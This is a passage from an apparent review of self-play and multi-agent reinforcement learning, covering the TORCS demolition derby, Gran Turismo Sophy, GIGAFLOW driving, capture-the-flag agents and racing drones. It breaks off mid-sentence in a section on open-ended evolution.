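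AdA, XLand's successor, provides more direct evidence. In the main experiment of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the agent trained alone. The researchers then tested it and a group of people on 30 hand-written tasks that it had not seen, with several attempts at each. Both improved from one attempt to the next, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's. For part of this comparison, the researchers rescaled each group's scores by its own best result, so it reflects how fast the players adapted more than how well they played. They also trained a separate agent on a mixture of single-agent and fully cooperative tasks, so that agent had no rivals either.

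A large space of tasks and a good way of choosing among them were therefore enough to produce this kind of adaptation without competition, at least within that space. Competition might also have helped. However, AdA's designers had to build the task space themselves, and the original reason for having rivals set the tasks was to avoid that work.

### What happens when one side does not learn

A more direct way to measure the effect of competition is to stop one competitor from learning. Hill (2025) did this in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, using a small game in which four defenders guard one end of a ten-lane board. An attacker creates enemy units and chooses the lane, speed, health and other properties of each. More powerful units use more of the attacker's energy. The defenders try to survive as long as possible.

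Hill counted four tactics. Defenders "spread" when they all stayed in different lanes for five steps, and "focused" when at least three of them shared a lane for two steps. The attacker "flanked" when it created units near both edges at almost the same time, and used a "tandem" when it created one unit directly after another in the same lane. The table gives the share of episodes in which each tactic appeared after 500 episodes of training, averaged over 100 runs.

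| Who learned | Episode length (steps) | Spreading | Focusing | Flanking | Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 83 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Neither side | 19 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Defenders only | 216 | 13.2% | 9.3% | – | – |
| Attacker only | 14 | – | – | 13.7% | 21.2% |

Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produced the tactics, and that one side's progress stalled when the other stopped adapting. But the side that didn't learn acted at random from the first episode, so it was weak as well as unchanging. Defenders facing random units had little need to coordinate, and an attacker facing random defenders could win in 14 steps with almost any tactic. The experiment shows that an agent doesn't learn tactics it has no use for, but it can't show whether progress would also stall against a skilled opponent that stopped adapting.

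Episode length also exaggerates the difference for the attacker. An attacker that trained against learning defenders flanked 4.85 times per episode, compared with 0.18 times for one that faced random defenders, a ratio of about 26. But the first attacker's episodes were six times as long, so the ratio per step is a little over four. Correcting for episode length widens the difference for the defenders, since those who faced a random attacker had much longer episodes and still hardly ever coordinated.

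A fairer control would freeze a skilled opponent and give the learner the same number of games against it. In two experiments from 2026, training against a series of improving opponents also worked better than the alternative, which was a fixed program in Core War and random noise in the wind-farm study. But Sakana AI tested its Core War programs in the game they had evolved for, and Quick and colleagues tested their wind-farm controllers against adversaries, which the better controller had trained against.

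To separate the effect of competition from that of more experience, researchers would need to give several groups of agents the same number of steps in the same world. One group could face improving rivals, another the same rivals in random order, and a third a varied set of tasks with no rivals. The researchers would then have to test every group on a task that none of them had practised.

### What counts as transfer

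All of these tests, including XLand's unfamiliar games, kept the agent in the simulator where it had learned, which makes transfer easier than it looks. Every XLand task uses the same controls and the same four object shapes in three colours, and defines its goal using the same small set of relations. An agent that has learned what "near the purple sphere" means can use that knowledge in a game it has never played. This ability is useful, and demanding when the world is also new, but it doesn't require the agent to learn what a new kind of object does or interpret a new kind of goal.

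An agent may also learn things that are true only in its simulator. In hide-and-seek, box surfing beat the hiders' best defence because an agent could push itself along while standing on a box. A seeker that tried this in a simulator with stricter physics, or in a real room, would not move. Ramp climbing would have a better chance of carrying over, since ramps work in much the same way in most environments. Both skills work in hide-and-seek, so only a test in a different environment could show whether one carries over better than the other.

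## What does a demolition derby reward?

The Demolition Derby gave the win to the last car still running. Whether this rewarded aggression depends on the number of cars, because a driver with one rival eventually has to beat it, while a driver with seven can let them wreck each other.

### The arena and the damage rule

The contest ran in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The simulator updates the physics every 0.002 seconds and lets a driving program act every 0.02 seconds (Wymann, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, *TORCS*, 2015). It models the car's mass, its suspension, the grip of its tyres on different surfaces, and the slipstream behind other cars.

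According to the GECCO (2012) rules, the arena was a circular asphalt track 640 metres long and 90 metres wide. Each car had 36 sensors for opponents, with a range of 300 metres, and 19 for the edges of the track. If the length was measured along the middle of the track, the arena was about 294 metres across, so the sensors could reach any rival. The program also received its car's speed, the damage to its own car and the damage it had done to others. It controlled the steering, accelerator, brake, clutch and gears.

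The distance sensors had no noise. A blog post from the time, *Robot car virtual contest and demolition derby*, points out that a real robot car has to use cameras, radar and similar instruments to work out where the road and the other cars are. The derby left out that problem and tested only control and tactics.

Cars took no damage from hitting a wall or from a frontal crash. To wreck a rival, a car had to hit it from the side or from behind. GECCO says the rule was meant to encourage strategic driving and make the results less random. A Slashdot reader complained in 2010 that real derbies work the other way round. The front of a real car holds the engine and radiator, so most drivers reverse into their rivals. The same reader also quoted rules from that year's contest that doubled the damage from hits to the rear and reset every car's damage to zero whenever a competitor was wrecked.

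The damage rule makes position matter more than force. A head-on crash damages neither car, so a car that keeps its nose pointed at its only rival is safe, and a duel is mostly about getting behind the other car. With seven rivals, no car can face them all at once. Chasing one exposes the attacker's rear to others, so much of the risk in an attack comes from cars other than the target. If each of the other six has a 3% chance of wrecking the attacker during the chase, the combined risk is about 17%.

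### Qualifying, the final and the winners

Entries first competed one-on-one. The best eight then fought all at once in ten final matches, and the car that won the most of these won the contest. With only ten matches, an entry exactly as good as the other seven has about a 26% chance of winning none of them.

The derby's 2012 winners were Anderson Rocha Tavares, Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos, Renato de Pontes Pereira, Sergio Montazzolli Silva and Ana L. C. Bazzan. GECCO lists their names but not how their car drove or how they built it. EvoRobocode, a contest for simulated tanks at the same conference, required entrants to submit a short paper on how they had used evolutionary computation, which the judges took into account. Derby entrants needed to submit only their program, in Java or C++, so the result can't show whether evolved drivers do better than hand-written ones.

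### When attacking pays

Suppose n equally good cars are left, and one of them has a chance to attack. If it attacks, either it drops out, with probability r, or its target does. The remaining cars are still equally good.

- If the car waits, its chance of winning stays at 1/n.
- If it attacks, its chance is (1 − r)/(n − 1).

Attacking is better when the risk, r, is less than 1/n, where n is the number of cars. That threshold is 50% in a duel and 12.5% with eight cars.

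The threshold is so low because the attacker shares the benefit with every other survivor. Removing one of eight cars raises each survivor's chance of winning from 1/8 to 1/7, a gain of about 1.8 percentage points. The six bystanders gain as much as the attacker without taking any risk.

| Cars left | Chance if the car waits | Highest risk worth taking | Chance if it attacks at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
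| 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

An attack with a 30% risk is therefore well worth making in qualifying but not at the start of the final. Cars trained by self-play only in duels would learn to take risks that lose eight-car matches. A patient style, like the Lurker's in the invented derby, could be mediocre in duels and still win in a crowd. The best entry would attack freely in qualifying, wait at the start of the final, and attack again once few cars were left.

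In 2010, a Slashdot reader proposed training a car to sit on the sidelines until only one opponent was left, but recognized that everyone else might do the same.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the cars are equal. If each car's chance of winning is instead proportional to its strength, an attack improves the attacker's chance of winning when the risk is lower than the target's chance of winning the match. A favourite with a 40% chance is worth attacking at a risk of up to 40%, but a car with a 5% chance is worth attacking only at a risk of up to 5%. A car that looks strong will therefore attract attacks, which gives good drivers another reason to stay out of the early fighting.

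It also assumes that a successful attacker is at full strength afterward. The 2010 reset rule made this roughly true, because every time a car was wrecked, all the others were repaired. Without the reset, suppose the attacker ends up half as strong as each of the six cars that stayed away. Its chance of winning is then 0.5/6.5, or 7.7%, so attacking would be a mistake even if the attack were certain to succeed.

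Many attacks also end with both cars still running. With eight cars, the condition is then that an attack removes the target more than seven times as often as it removes the attacker.

Waiting may be dangerous too. Suppose a nearby rival has a 30% chance of wrecking the waiting car, all else equal. Waiting then leaves the car with only 70% of its 1/8 chance of winning, and attacking that rival first is the better choice if the risk of being wrecked in the attack is below about 39%. A fast car that can keep its distance has less reason to attack first than a slow one in the middle of the pack.

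Finally, waiting only works if other cars fight. If all eight cars kept their distance, there would be no last car standing. If such a match counted as a win for nobody, a car whose rivals never moved would do better to attack at almost any risk, though it would do better still if another car attacked first.

These calculations show what the rules favour, though the 2012 finalists may have driven quite differently. They also show that competition among the same cars in the same arena can favour opposite behaviour depending on how many take part, even though the pressure to win is just as strong in both cases.

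### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that Sony built for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, had to win without hitting anyone. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how the team arrived at the agent's reward.

The designers first rewarded the agent for progress round the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. This produced fast laps but poor racing. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance, because following earned plenty of reward and trying to pass risked a crash. This was a kind of waiting, as in the derby, but with a different cause. The designers then added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it.

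Contact was harder to score. In Gran Turismo, as in real motor racing, human stewards consider the circumstances when deciding who deserves a penalty. The game registered that two cars had touched but not whose fault it was. Wurman and colleagues tried to assign blame automatically, but attempts to do so more accurately produced policies that stewards and test drivers considered much too aggressive. They eventually penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in, whoever caused it, and increased the penalty when the collision was probably unacceptable.

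They also trained versions with parts of the collision penalty removed. These agents became notably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged them far too unsportsmanlike. This is better evidence about the effect of rules than the derby can offer, because the designers changed only the reward.

Ordinary self-play was inadequate. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself has not been trained for this, so it runs into the back of the other car and gets a penalty. Unlike in Go or chess, where an opponent's mistake can only help you, another driver's mistake can make you lose the race. The designers therefore added agents from earlier experiments and the game's own slower drivers as opponents. They needed a mix because training against the game's drivers alone made the agent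 too aggressive, and training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive.

The automatic curriculum of racing against rivals also failed to supply some of the tasks that the agent needed. In a slingshot pass, a car follows another closely on a long straight to reduce its air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The chance may come a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. A retired competitive driver helped the designers pick out such situations, and they set them up with variations throughout training.

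The agent trained on 10 to 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 cars. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the players in the reference data, and it kept improving for at least nine days and more than 45,000 hours of driving. In July 2021 it competed against three top players in time trials.

| Track | Human driver | Human's best time (seconds) | Sophy's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
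| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

Racing against other cars was harder, and Sophy lost its first team match that month. In October, four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best players on the same tracks. The copies took first and second place in all three races and won by 104 points to 52.

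The agent had some of the advantages of a derby car. It received a map of the track and the exact position and speed of nearby cars, so it did not have to recognise anything by sight. Wurman and colleagues say that it lacked strategic judgement about when and how to try a pass. It had also trained for days on the tracks used in the matches, so the results do not show how it would do on a new one. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a first-round referee found the work sound and the results impressive but doubted that they were general or novel enough for the journal.

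### GIGAFLOW and ordinary traffic

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play have come in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably general-sum, meaning the players can gain or lose together. In a race, one driver can only move up if another moves down, but on an ordinary road both drivers benefit from not crashing.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple showed that self-play can work for driving too, using GIGAFLOW, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among other cars that used the same policy, without any recordings of human drivers. It then beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks that other groups had built. These benchmarks were a harder test than a match against familiar rivals because the policy had not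 trained on their roads or traffic.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the policy also drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road, in a long self-play test. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, and the rate in San Francisco may be as high as one crash per 24,800 kilometres. GIGAFLOW's figure is nearly four times the national one, but the comparison favours the policy because the human figures come from real roads, with rain, pedestrians and bad drivers, while the policy shared simulated roads with copies of itself. Sony's designers had found that racing only against copies leaves an agent unprepared for people.

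As in Diplomacy, copies can develop shared habits that people do not have. For example, simulated cars might all pull out into gaps that a human would leave alone. They avoid crashing into each other because each is trained to handle this behaviour, but a human driver might not expect it. *SPACeR* (2025) calls GIGAFLOW's policies robust but names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Its method rewards the learner for behaving like a large model that imitates human driving. An earlier method, Human-Regularized PPO, penalises the learner for straying from a small set of human examples.

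*TerraZero* (2026) objects that this second method ties the policy to the recorded examples and keeps self-play from exploring beyond them. It credits GIGAFLOW's robustness partly to domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any one set of them. But it also notes that GIGAFLOW's maps were all synthetic and its vehicles all handled the same way. A lorry that needs twice as long to stop would be new to such a policy.

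GIGAFLOW and similar simulators are fast because they leave out camera images. Photorealistic simulators include them but run too slowly for training on this scale. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tries to address this by training policies to drive from images with a method based on DAgger, in which a learner acts and a teacher shows it what it should have done in the situations it got into. After light adaptation of the part that processes the images, the policies' skill carried over to real-world observations, and more training kept improving them. Good results on benchmarks made from real observations don't yet show that the policies could drive a car in traffic, where other drivers react to what it does.

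In August 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reported an attempt to work towards GIGAFLOW's results with PufferDrive, another fast simulator, with the aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The new policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's, but the researchers had made major changes to the training and were not trying to match the benchmark scores, so the shortfall does not show that the original results were wrong. The reward settings worked as intended: by changing the settings each car received, the researchers could fill the simulated roads with cars that drove in different ways.

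## Does self-play work for real drones and for team games such as capture the flag?

Self-play has produced strong teams in simulated capture the flag and, by 2026, racing drones that could share a laboratory track with rivals. There is much less evidence that it works outside the laboratory. In boat trials in 2023, hand-written rules easily beat agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the drone that won a tournament against human champions in 2025 had trained alone.

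### Capture the flag in Quake III

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained agents to play the game in Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. Each team tries to carry off the other's flag while protecting its own, and tagging an opponent sends them back to their starting point. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the pixels on their own screens and acted through an emulated game controller. The map changed from match to match, so the agents could not rely on memorising one layout.

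The agents had to learn all this only from whether their team won each match. This was hard because an untrained agent moving at random will hardly ever bring a flag back to its base, and the result of the match doesn't show which of its thousands of actions helped.

DeepMind's solution was to let each agent learn its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise these rewards, while a slower evolutionary process across a population of 30 agents adjusted them, favouring those that led to wins. For example, an agent that valued tagging so highly that it ignored the flags would lose matches, so selection would work against that setting. The population also supplied a variety of teammates and opponents, so an agent could not rely on the habits of one partner.

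Over about 450,000 training games, the agents' Elo rating rose from about 500, the level of random play, to nearly 1,600. They passed average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000. Agents trained by ordinary self-play stayed close to the random level. Those that also received hand-chosen rewards for intermediate events did much better but peaked below the strong humans. The winning agents also had a different kind of network, with one part that worked quickly and another slowly, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the population.

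DeepMind then held a tournament in which 40 people played with and against the agents in random combinations. The agents had never trained with a human teammate, yet they won more often than the people did, and participants rated them in a survey as more collaborative than human players.

The agents reacted very quickly and tagged accurately, which could have explained their success. The researchers therefore trained a version that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to human reaction times. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against it, and intermediate players won 12%. People testing whether the agents could be exploited won 30%, which suggests that looking for weaknesses helped. AlphaStar's anonymous matches on Battle.net included no such test.

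The agents learned some tactics familiar to human players, such as defending their own base, waiting in the opponent's base and following a teammate. They followed teammates less later in training, as they learned to divide the work. Jaderberg and colleagues also extended the method to the full game, with professionally played maps, extra equipment and other team modes. In test matches of the full game, the agents were starting to challenge the researchers. As with AlphaZero, this mainly shows that the training method works on related games.

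### Drone swarms at Camp Roberts

In DARPA's tournament, people rather than algorithms did the learning. DARPA says it supplied the aircraft, much of the software, some example tactics and a virtual environment for practice, and teams of 11 to 21 students designed their own tactics.

They played in a cube of airspace 500 metres on a side, starting 78 metres above the ground. Each team had 20 fixed-wing drones and 20 quadrotors and could compete with up to 25 aircraft at once in each of two 30-minute rounds. The flag was a large inflatable target on the ground. According to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017), teams could score in three ways:

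- by hitting an opponent's drone in the air with a simulated weapon;
- by landing a drone on the opponent's flag;
- by launching many drones quickly and keeping them in the air for a long time.

| Match | Score | Aircraft competing | Hits in the air | Landings on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force v Army | 58–30 | 20 v 20 | 13 v 6 | 0 v 1 |
| Navy v Army | 70–37 | 20 v 25 | 16 v 8 | 5 v 3 |
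| Navy v Air Force | 86–81 | 25 v 25 | 19 v 18 | 6 v 4 |

Because launching and endurance earned points, a team could gain from good ground crews as well as clever tactics. In the first match, the Army took an early lead, but the Air Force got a large swarm into the air sooner, which DARPA considers decisive. The next day, however, the Army lost to the Navy by 33 points despite fielding five more aircraft.

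Before the tournament, no team had flown more than four aircraft at once. By the third day, 60 were in the air for the final match, including five in reserve on each side. The lead changed four times during the match.

Scores rose every day, but so did fleet sizes. The Army scored 1.5 points per competing aircraft in both of its matches, and the Navy went from 3.5 to 3.4. Only the Air Force improved on this measure, from 2.9 to 3.2. The other teams may still have learned, because their opponents had also gained experience. The mix of aircraft is a clearer sign of adaptation. Quadrotors made only one hit in the air during the second match. By the final, the Navy had gone from 11 fixed-wing drones to 20, and the Air Force from 10 to 18, while each had added only one or two quadrotors.

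In the final, so many aircraft were flying that they strained the communications network, making it harder for the people on both teams to send commands and change tactics. A self-play program could have played thousands of practice matches overnight, but it would have needed a simulator that reproduced the aircraft, the weather and the overloaded network.

### Boats that would not attack

A capture-the-flag contest for small uncrewed boats in October 2023 included agents trained in simulation. Six teams from universities and defence laboratories played 22 two-against-two games, and *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A boat earned 1 point for grabbing the opponent's flag and 2 more for bringing it home. Defenders could tag intruders on their own side of the field,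 and a tagged boat had to return to its base before playing on.

| Type of entry | Appearances | Average grabs | Average captures | Average tags | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default opponent | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hand-written rules | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | Below 1 | Below 1 | 3 | Below 1 |

The default opponent was deliberately simple. One of its boats headed straight for the enemy flag and ignored the defenders, while the other circled its own team's flag and ignored the attackers. This opponent still scored far more than the trained agents.

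The most successful rule-based entry, from a laboratory at MIT, was hardly more complicated. Both boats attacked until an opponent entered their half, went back to tag it, and then attacked again. Tagging an intruder left the opponents with one defender against two attackers. The designers developed this strategy by revising their rules during the first few days of the competition, much as the students at Camp Roberts had adapted between matches.

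The trained agents, by contrast, stayed near their own flag or kept to the sides of the field. They tagged as many boats as the rule-based teams did but almost never scored. Beason and colleagues attribute this to the reward signals. During training, an agent had to perform a long series of actions to capture a flag, so it rarely experienced the benefit of attacking and had little reason to take risks.

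The default rewards of the training program help to explain the problem. An agent gained 50 for grabbing a flag, 100 for capturing it and 100 for tagging an opponent who was not carrying a flag, and it lost 100 if an opponent tagged it. Suppose an attack either succeeds completely, with probability p, or ends when a defender tags the boat on its way to the flag. The expected reward is then

150p − 100(1 − p)

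which is positive only if p is above 40%. In the real game, the same successful attack was worth 3 points and a failed one cost only time and position. Tagging earned no points at all. The entrants changed these values in various ways, so the calculation does not describe any particular entry, but it shows how a reward meant to teach the game can teach an agent to stay at home. Self-play would not necessarily correct this. If both teams learn to guard their flags, neither gives the other a reason to do anything else, and the trained boats did in fact rarely engage when they met each other.

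Agents that chose among ready-made behaviours, such as guarding the flag or avoiding opponents, learned sensible play faster than agents that set speed and direction directly. They were also slightly less cautious, though they still defended too much.

The contest wasn't a clean comparison between rules and learning, because a change of test site caused configuration problems for the trained agents, which also did not work properly with the compulsory collision-avoidance system. Wind and rough water pushed several of them out of bounds because they kept so close to the edge. Beason and colleagues expect better rewards and closer integration with the boats' software to narrow the gap. Still, the trials show that self-play did not, in this case, prepare the agents for their opponents or for conditions on the water.

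### From simulation to flight

Trial and error requires so many attempts that researchers nearly always train robots in simulation first. The simulator never matches the real machine exactly. Real motors respond a little late, batteries weaken, propellers vary, sensors make errors, and air behaves in complicated ways at high speed. Researchers call this mismatch the simulation-to-reality gap, or reality gap. A policy that depends on an inaccurate detail of the simulation, as the box-surfing seekers did in hide-and-seek, may fail on a real robot.

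The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means randomly varying the simulated conditions, as GIGAFLOW also did. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a racing drone from Delft University of Technology that depended heavily on this method. For most of the drone's flight policies, they varied nearly every physical quantity in the model by 40% or 50%. With a 50% range, for example, a drag coefficient estimated at 1 would vary between 0.5 and 1.5.

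The real drone's lap times closely matched those in simulation. Its crash rate was less predictable, because the simulator did not reproduce errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. The drone made that estimate by combining readings from motion sensors with the gates it detected through a single camera. In tight turns, the forces and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity, which made the position estimate badly wrong and caused crashes. The team added a check that replaced implausible readings with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. One fast policy completed two of four flights without the check and all three with it. The sample is tiny, but the team also found from flight recordings that the corrected estimate would have tracked the drone accurately in the flights that crashed.

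Robustness also meant slower flight. The most reliable policy completed 88% of its 43 flights but took about 23 seconds to fly the two-lap course, compared with about 16 for the fastest policy.

Many laboratory drones don't have to estimate their own position because they use motion capture, in which cameras around the room track every object precisely. Whether a drone had this help makes a large difference to what its result proves. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that its drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with motion capture, but describes it only as competitive against a champion in an arena without it.

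### Did Delft's winning drone train against opponents?

In April 2025, the Delft drone won the main time trial at a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers allowed no outside tracking system. It then won a knockout tournament that included three human world champions. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, describes this as the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international race. *Science Robotics* published the team's research in October 2026.

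The drone did not learn by self-play. Bahnam and colleagues describe a training simulator that contained one drone and a course, and none of the reward terms they list concerns a rival. The policy received an estimate of the drone's own state, such as its position, speed and orientation, and sent commands directly to the four motors. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*) that training ran in a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator", without simulated vision.

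The drone was fast enough to win head-to-head races by flying them as time trials, since a drone in front has little need to know what is happening behind it. In the first two knockout rounds it recorded times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while neither of its human opponents recorded a time.

The same approach failed in a race between four AI drones. The Delft drone took off first and flew so much faster than some of the others that it had to lap them. It could not detect other drones, so it flew into one and finished third. This result shows what solo training leaves out more clearly than any of the drone's victories, because the opponent had become a moving obstacle.

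### Adding one rival

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio of the University of Pennsylvania tested the effect of training a drone against a rival. Two simulated drones learned at the same time. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. Small penalties discouraged crashes and violent turns. Researchers usually reward racing drones instead for every bit of progress towards the next gate.

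That usual reward worked well on two open courses, where drones trained alone with it completed 100% and 98% of their runs. When the researchers added obstacles, the success rate fell to zero on both courses. The obstacles forced drones to move away from the next gate before they could reach it, and the reward penalised them for moving away.

In a more informative comparison, a drone trained with the new reward but without a rival. A drone that trains alone is always in the lead, so it collects the full reward for every gate and has much less reason to hurry. On the two open courses, it was 11% and 13% slower than a drone trained alone with the progress reward. On the harder course with obstacles, it completed some laps but never a full three-lap run. The drones trained with the same reward and a rival succeeded on the obstacle courses and won 91% of their simulated races on average. These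 two groups were meant to differ only in the number of drones, so this is fairly direct evidence that competition itself improved the flying.

The researchers then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones. Average speed in flight differed from average speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second for the competitive policy and 0.76 for the solo policy with the progress reward. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that a rival adds variation to training, much like domain randomisation. But the two policies differed in their rewards as well as in whether they trained against an opponent, so the smaller gap might have come from the reward. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need the same measurement for the drone that trained alone with the competitive reward. They also flew only three races for each pairing.

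The drones raced differently depending on what their opponent did. In one real race, the leader swung wide near a gate and forced the other drone into its frame. In simulation, one drone's top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second after its opponent crashed, since it no longer had to fly as fast to collect its rewards.

Unfamiliar opponents were still a problem, and a bad opponent can be harder to handle than a good one if nothing like it appeared in training. The researchers had also trained a policy alongside a rival using the progress reward plus an extra reward for overtaking. This policy flew badly in reality and lost to both types of solo-trained drone. Yet all three of its races against the competitive policy ended in draws, because its erratic flying made the better drone crash, twice when that drone was clearly ahead.

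### Four drones and five ways to train

The most thorough test so far comes from the University of Zurich, where Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five training methods in races between four drones:

- **Solo training** ignored opponents altogether.
- **Independent learning** trained four policies together, each able to observe the other three.
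- **Fictitious self-play** trained a policy against its own earlier versions, with recent ones appearing more often.
- **League training** used earlier versions 75% of the time and otherwise chose from 20 fixed policies, four trained solo and 16 trained by independent learning.
- **League training with a simpler network** used the same opponents but joined their positions into one fixed list, instead of using an attention mechanism that can handle any number of rivals in any order.

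The researchers took four policies from each method and ran 64,000 simulated races, using 64 sets of starting positions for each of 1,000 combinations of opponents. The solo policies had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most of their races. Fictitious self-play policies averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the race distance. League policies completed the most distance and averaged 4.96 seconds, so flying more safely added only 0.03 seconds to a lap. Most crashes were with other drones, but league policies with the simpler network hit gates more often than drones. Training against good opponents therefore had to be combined with a suitable way of representing them.

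The league policies had an advantage in this test because they had trained against solo and independent policies, and both kinds were among the opponents. The fictitious self-play policies had trained only against themselves. Another experiment removed this advantage by racing each policy against copies of itself.

The four independent learners that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, because each had settled on a different line around the course. But when one of them raced three copies of itself, all four tried to fly the same line, and average race completion fell to about 60%. They had learned to avoid only the drones they trained with. Solo policies did even worse, with an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate.

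Policies trained with fictitious self-play and with league training both had completion rates of about 90% with four drones, the number used in training. With more drones, the league policies kept a higher completion rate, though it still fell to 56% with eight. Averaged over all group sizes, 23% of league-trained drones crashed, compared with 78% of solo-trained ones.

### The races against a champion

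Geles and colleagues next raced real 220-gram drones against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss champion. In solo time trials, he and the league policy both finished every attempt, and the policy's best time for three laps was 16.1 seconds to his 17.1. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three AI drones, he completed 58% and they completed 92%. He finished ahead of an AI drone only once, when two of them collided and he came second.

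Schaepper said that falling behind at the start pushed him towards riskier flying. The policy did not do this, and the researchers say it learned its caution through self-play, without explicit safety constraints. However, its reward function deducted points when a drone came within 20 centimetres of another or had any collision, and the researchers could make the policies safer and slower by increasing the penalty.

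Winning, however, made up little of the reward. In a 16-second race between four drones, one that led from start to finish would collect about 6 points more for its position than one that stayed last. Progress around the course was worth about 200 points over three laps. The experiment was therefore more a test of learning to fly fast among rivals than of the pressure to beat them.

As Geles and colleagues acknowledge, the scoring rule also affects which method looks best. Solo policies crashed often but took more first places in the simulated races than any other kind. A contest that counted only wins, as the Demolition Derby's final did, might favour them, while one that also gave points for second and third would favour the league.

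Nine races against one pilot, on a single circuit that the policies had trained on, are limited evidence for calling them "superhuman". A system of 42 cameras also gave each AI drone its own position and velocity and those of its rivals, while Schaepper had only the view from his own drone. The Delft drone flew with its own camera in an unfamiliar hall but could not detect opponents, whereas the Zurich drones could avoid opponents but depended on cameras around the room. A drone that used its own camera to avoid opponents would have to keep track of rivals that often fly out of its view.

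### Pursuit and interception

A drone can learn most of what it needs for racing while ignoring its rivals, but to intercept another drone it must respond to that drone's movements. A pursuer that practises only against targets on fixed paths may learn to predict those paths and then miss a target that dodges.

The 2026 work on net-carrying drones therefore trains the pursuers and the target in turn, with prioritised fictitious self-play. But the two sides can be unevenly matched. If the target is faster than its pursuers, they may never come close enough to learn how to use the net. If it is much slower, they may catch it without learning to anticipate its turns. The designers have to choose speeds, starting distances and net sizes that give both sides a chance, so they set by hand some of the difficulty that self-play was supposed to set automatically.

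## Has any artificial system shown open-ended evolution?

No artificial system has clearly produced novelty that keeps building on itself the way life on Earth has. Several have kept producing new forms for a while, and at least one has passed a published test of unbounded evolution. How close the best systems come depends on what counts as new, and researchers have measured novelty in two quite different ways.

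### Counting what lasts

Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard introduced the older approach in 1992. The researcher picks a kind of component, such as a gene or a species, and gives each component i a counter aᵢ(t) that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. If D(t) components exist at time t, their average activity is

Ā(t) = (1 / D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t)

A component can also last through luck. To allow for this, the researcher runs a "shadow" copy of the system with the same number of births and deaths but with survivors picked at random. If hardly anything in the shadow lasts beyond 50 steps, a component that lasts longer than that in the real system has probably proved useful and counts as significant new activity. Evolution is unbounded on this measure if significant new components keep arriving and total activity keeps growing.

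In 1998, Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder tested for unbounded evolution using statistics on whether new components persist. The fossil record passed, but none of the artificial systems they tested did. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that Geb, his simulated world of competing agents with evolving neural networks, passed the test. This did not settle whether Geb's evolution was open-ended, because new components could persist without being more complex or interesting than the old ones. The result can also depend on what the researcher counts as a component.

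### Novel and learnable

The definition that Hughes and colleagues propose starts from an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which could be organisms, policies or scientific papers. At time t, the observer has seen the first t artefacts and uses them to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E denotes an average over chance. The system is novel if

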